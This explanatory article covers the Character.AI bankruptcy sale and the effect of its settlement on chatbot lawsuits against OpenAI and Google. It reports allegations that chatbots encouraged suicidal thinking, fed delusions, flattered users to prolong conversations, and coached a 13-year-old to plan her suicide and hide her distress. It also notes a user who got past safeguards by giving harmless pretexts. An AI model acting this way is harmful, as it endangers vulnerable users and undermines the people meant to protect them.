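A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the company. Unless the bankruptcy judge lifts the stay, a family with an unsettled claim can't start or continue a suit against Character Technologies over harm that occurred before the filing, but it can file a claim in the bankruptcy. If the company disputes a claim for injury or death, a federal district court has to try it instead of the bankruptcy court. A family that wins there still has to share the available money with the other creditors.

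The bankruptcy stay doesn't stop a government from enforcing laws that protect the public, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can generally continue their suits. They can ask a court to order changes to the app and set the amount of a penalty, but to collect the money they have to go through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

Google and the founders are not bankrupt, so the stay doesn't ordinarily protect them. Bankruptcy judges occasionally extend it to other defendants, for example when the bankrupt company has promised to cover their losses and would in effect be paying for the suit. Without such an order, a family could proceed against Google alone, but it would have to prove Google's own role in the app. No court tested that part of Garcia's case against evidence.

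### The sale

Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer of a whole company normally takes on its debts and lawsuits. In a free-and-clear sale, the buyer gets only the assets, and people with claims against the old company seek payment from the sale proceeds. A family harmed before the sale could therefore lose the chance to sue the new owner, even though the same app would still be running. Any private safety promises in the January settlement might not bind the buyer either.

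This protection has limits. The new owner is responsible for its own conduct after the sale. Courts have also refused to enforce such sales against people who never received proper notice. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled on this ground for General Motors customers whose cars had defective ignition switches, after the company sold its business through bankruptcy. Some parents may not yet know that their child used Character.AI, so notice could become an issue here too.

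Disney opened the bidding at $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. Forty states, the District of Columbia and the US Trustee, a federal official who monitors bankruptcies, objected to the auction rules. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that the objections would fail, but the company dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, according to Rijo. A judge can approve a sale free and clear on the ground of consent, among others, so the change helps families who missed the notice. Shannon approved the rules on 4 November. The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gave people with claims until 18 November to object to the sale itself.

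The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Disney won its licence and some of the company's legal claims for the original $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million. The two bids total more than $52 million, but creditors will receive less because part of the larger bid is not cash and the costs of the case will be deducted.

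Neither sale was final in early December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month if Shannon approved them.

State attorneys general were still pressing for protection of users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions set by a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether the company had built its models from data it had no right to use.

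The company says that under-18s' accounts and the associated data will not go to Smirks and Pangs. That should keep many children's chat histories out of the sale, if the company has identified the children correctly. Smirks and Pangs is also buying models trained on children's conversations, and the exclusion doesn't settle what happens to those models.

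## What does the settlement mean for later lawsuits over chatbots?

The settlement gives later plaintiffs no legal rule to rely on. It ended the five suits by contract before any appeals court had ruled or any jury had decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether it harmed the children, or whether Google shared the blame. Later plaintiffs can cite Judge Conway's May 2025 order, but other judges need not follow it. Most of the questions she left open have come up again in suits over OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

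### What can a later plaintiff use?

A family that sues a chatbot company can't present the January deal as proof that the company was at fault. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim, and state courts generally have similar rules. Without these rules, few defendants would settle, because the next plaintiff could show the payment to a jury as an admission of fault. A lawyer may still mention a settlement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness has a reason to favour one side.

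The defendants can also contest the same points again. A court can hold a party to a finding from an earlier case only if the earlier court actually decided the point and its decision was final. Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true and issued no final judgment on them. In the next suit, Google can deny everything it denied in Orlando, and the new plaintiff has to gather the evidence from scratch. Garcia's lawyers may not be free to share some of what they obtained, because Character Technologies claimed it was confidential.

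The order came from a federal trial judge, so it doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. They may follow it as persuasive authority if they find its reasoning convincing. A First Amendment ruling by the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama would have bound every federal trial judge in those states. But even that court could only have predicted how Florida's supreme court would decide whether an app is a "product" under state law.

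Parties who settle sometimes ask the judge to withdraw an unwelcome ruling, and withdrawal would make it much less useful to cite. There is no report that Conway withdrew hers. A month after the settlement, the legal scholar Calvert still quoted it in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about how much the order decided. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Garcia's co-counsel Meetali Jain said the order recognised Garcia's right to hold companies accountable "for marketing a defective product". *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes it more narrowly, as covering only defects in an app's design. The narrow reading is closer to the order's text, and later defendants will probably argue that the complaints against them are about ideas rather than design.

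### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents allege that it encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* names several OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. Like Garcia, the Raines claim strict liability and negligence for both the design and the lack of warnings.

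The case against OpenAI is simpler than Garcia's case against Google, because OpenAI built and runs ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT is also a more general product than Character.AI, which offered role-play with invented characters. People use ChatGPT for homework and office work, so a court would have to weigh any restriction against many more ordinary uses.

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California has a second test for defects, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The choice of test could matter a great deal, because the expectations test doesn't require anyone to consider what other users would have lost under a safer design.

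OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. It also said he had got around the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

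Their son's history of suicidal thoughts is a serious obstacle to the Raines proving causation. The hundred referrals could help either side, because they show that the safeguards often worked but also that the system kept detecting danger and the conversations continued. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court delayed any ruling on these arguments. His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others over ChatGPT and paused all twelve, including any challenges to the complaints, until a single judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because their suit was older than most of the others and a delay would set it back more.

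Most of these plaintiffs are in a different position from Garcia, whose case drew much of its force from Sewell's age. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the lawyers' breakdown of the first eight suits. Only two involve minors, and five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Missing age checks and parental warnings matter less when the user is an adult, and courts generally expect adults to judge for themselves what they read.

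The California suits are still more likely than Garcia's was to produce a rule that other courts must follow. One judge can decide the shared legal questions for a dozen cases, and Murphy named the state appeals court that would review the decisions. If that court published an opinion, trial courts across California would have to follow it unless another of the state's appeals courts disagreed. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which both represented Garcia, were among those who asked for the cases to be grouped, and they pointed to the "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

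A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that a state suit over the same deaths should block this one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg also declined to pause the case, because the state suit would not resolve every claim. The dispute was about which court should hear the claims, so Seeborg did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech or whether its design is defective.

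Conway's order may be most useful in another Florida case. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

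If Florida law governs the widow's claims, the judge will have to consider the state's rule on foreseeable risks, which Conway used to find a duty of care in Garcia's case. The widow's case is harder because her husband was not the one using the chatbot, and she has to connect OpenAI to a crime that another person chose to commit.

### The suits against Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google in early March 2026 over the suicide of his adult son, Jonathan. He alleges that two months of conversations with Gemini sent Jonathan on imagined violent missions and ended in his death. A Google spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. Bloomberg Law described the suit as apparently the first wrongful-death case over Gemini.

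In November a North Carolina couple sued Google on behalf of their 13-year-old daughter, whom the complaint calls Emma. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on its laptops but not Google's search engine, which includes a Gemini-powered chat feature called AI Mode. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, says she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", and her parents intervened in time.

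Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them.

Emma's parents claim that Google itself designed, released and distributed the dangerous product, so they don't need the theories that Garcia used to connect Google to another company's app. They also say they didn't know their daughter could reach a chatbot, because she used it only on a laptop the school required. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) lists eight claims against Google and its parent company Alphabet, including strict liability, negligence and fraudulent concealment. The complaint cites tests by the research group KORA in which the Gemini model released that December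 handled teenagers' mental-health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. That could help show a defect, but the family would still have to prove that the defect caused Emma's crisis.

The family filed in a California state court on 2 November. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* says the case moved to federal court on 4 November, the day the family's lawyers announced the suit. Only a defendant can make that move. The family may ask the court to send the case back, since federal law restricts such moves by companies sued in their home state. If the case stays in federal court, the judge must still apply state law to the product claims.

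Parents from eight states took a different approach in a class action they filed on 1 December in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want no money, only an order that removes Gemini from Google's education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Google responded that schools control the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims.

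Google also lost an early ruling in a defamation case in July 2026, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue over false accusations allegedly made by Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Starbuck's case depends on treating the chatbot's output as a damaging statement, whereas Garcia wanted the court to treat harmful output as the result of a bad design. A win for Starbuck would therefore do little to support the product claims, but it would show that a chatbot company can be liable even if its chatbot's output counts as speech, because the First Amendment allows some liability for defamation.

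### State suits and new laws

Character Technologies still faced other lawsuits after the January settlement. Kentucky sued the company that month, and an unredacted version of its complaint became public in October. Pennsylvania sued in May.

States usually sue chatbot companies under laws that protect the public, such as those against unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike a grieving parent, a state can often win by proving what the company did, without proving that it caused a particular child's death. States also never accepted the app's terms of service, so the company can't rely on its arbitration clause against them as it did against the Texas families.

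New statutes may spare later families some of the arguments Garcia had to make, such as the one over a duty of care. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the start of 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit material shown to minors. Emma's parents are suing under it. They will have to show that a search engine's chat feature counts as a companion chatbot. Some of her use also came before the law took effect.

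Congress could settle whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Hanson (2026), in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws*, reported in April that 25 states were considering laws that would expose AI companies to civil suits if they failed to protect chatbot users, and that three states already had protections. Such statutes can create a duty or define what counts as a product, but they can't override the First Amendment.

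### Should strict liability cover what a chatbot writes?

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by Tone (2026) of the free-speech group FIRE, argues against it in detail. The article relies heavily on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals case about two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not.

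Tone argues that strict liability makes carmakers pay for defects because buyers can't inspect every part of a car, whereas readers can judge an idea and reject it. Tone also argues that because AI developers can't check every reply in advance, the threat of liability would push them to block whole subjects, including useful ones such as medicine and home repairs.

Plaintiffs' lawyers answer that they are suing over how the chatbots are engineered. Calvert quotes Jain calling ChatGPT "a product designed by people to manipulate and distort reality". In their request to group the ChatGPT suits, the lawyers object to a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, and constant efforts to prolong the conversation. A company could change any of these features without banning a topic.

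This answer works better for a chatbot's memory than for its flattery. A company can limit memory without deciding which ideas users may read, but flattery is harder to separate from content because it consists of what the chatbot writes. Tone cites a suit against Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide, in which the family blamed the recommendation algorithm. The court rejected the claim because it depended on the series' content. A judge who took that view of chatbots would dismiss much of what Conway allowed to proceed.

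Tone's comparison with readers is weakest for children. The article itself cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man drowned after another man taunted him into jumping into a trench. The court found no liability because it presumed that "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties" could ignore the taunts, but Sewell was 14. A mushroom guide also gives every reader the same text, while a chatbot can respond to a user who has just described a plan to die. Tone accepts this difference and agrees that cases in which a chatbot coaches a particular user through a harmful act are harder.

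Negligence is a middle course, because it requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. Tone opposes it for most chatbot output too, partly because a developer can't foresee what millions of users will do. That is a good objection to liability for a single bad answer, but it is much less convincing if the company's own systems had flagged the user as in danger.

AI companies may get less help from Section 230, the federal shield against liability for users' posts. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* points out that a chatbot's model generates the disputed text itself. Meta lost a social media addiction case and expected to overturn the result on appeal, according to the law firm. In that appeal, a higher court could address how to separate design from content before one does so in a chatbot case.

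### Does the settlement put pressure on other companies?

Supporters and critics of these suits largely agree that they change how companies behave. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that the growing number of cases could push Congress to pass safety standards, or lead judges to set them in practice. Calvert, who believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output, still expects more suits and advises companies to reduce the risk. Tone suspects that lawsuits may restrict what people can do with chatbots more than any other government action, and sees this as a danger.

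The settlement probably adds to the pressure on other chatbot companies, but it is hard to say how much. Because the terms are secret, those companies can't tell whether the defendants paid a large sum or a modest one to avoid a trial. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s doesn't help measure the settlement's effect either, since it came before the deal.

Calvert stresses that the settlement does not resolve whether a chatbot is a product or a service, what causes a suicide, or whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. FIRE had wanted an appeals court to rule on the speech question while Garcia's case was still pending. The settlement is weak evidence of how strong the families' claims were, because a company can reasonably settle a claim it expects to win, for example to avoid legal costs and months of testimony about a child's death.

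The families also had reason to avoid a ruling, because an appeals court could have rejected Conway's reasoning and weakened other parents' cases along with Garcia's. Courts will have other chances to rule on the speech and product questions, as Tone cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. They may not have another chance to consider Google's role in Character.AI. The main new suits target companies that run their own chatbots, so they don't test whether a company that invests in a chatbot maker and supplies its computing power can be liable for what the chatbot does.
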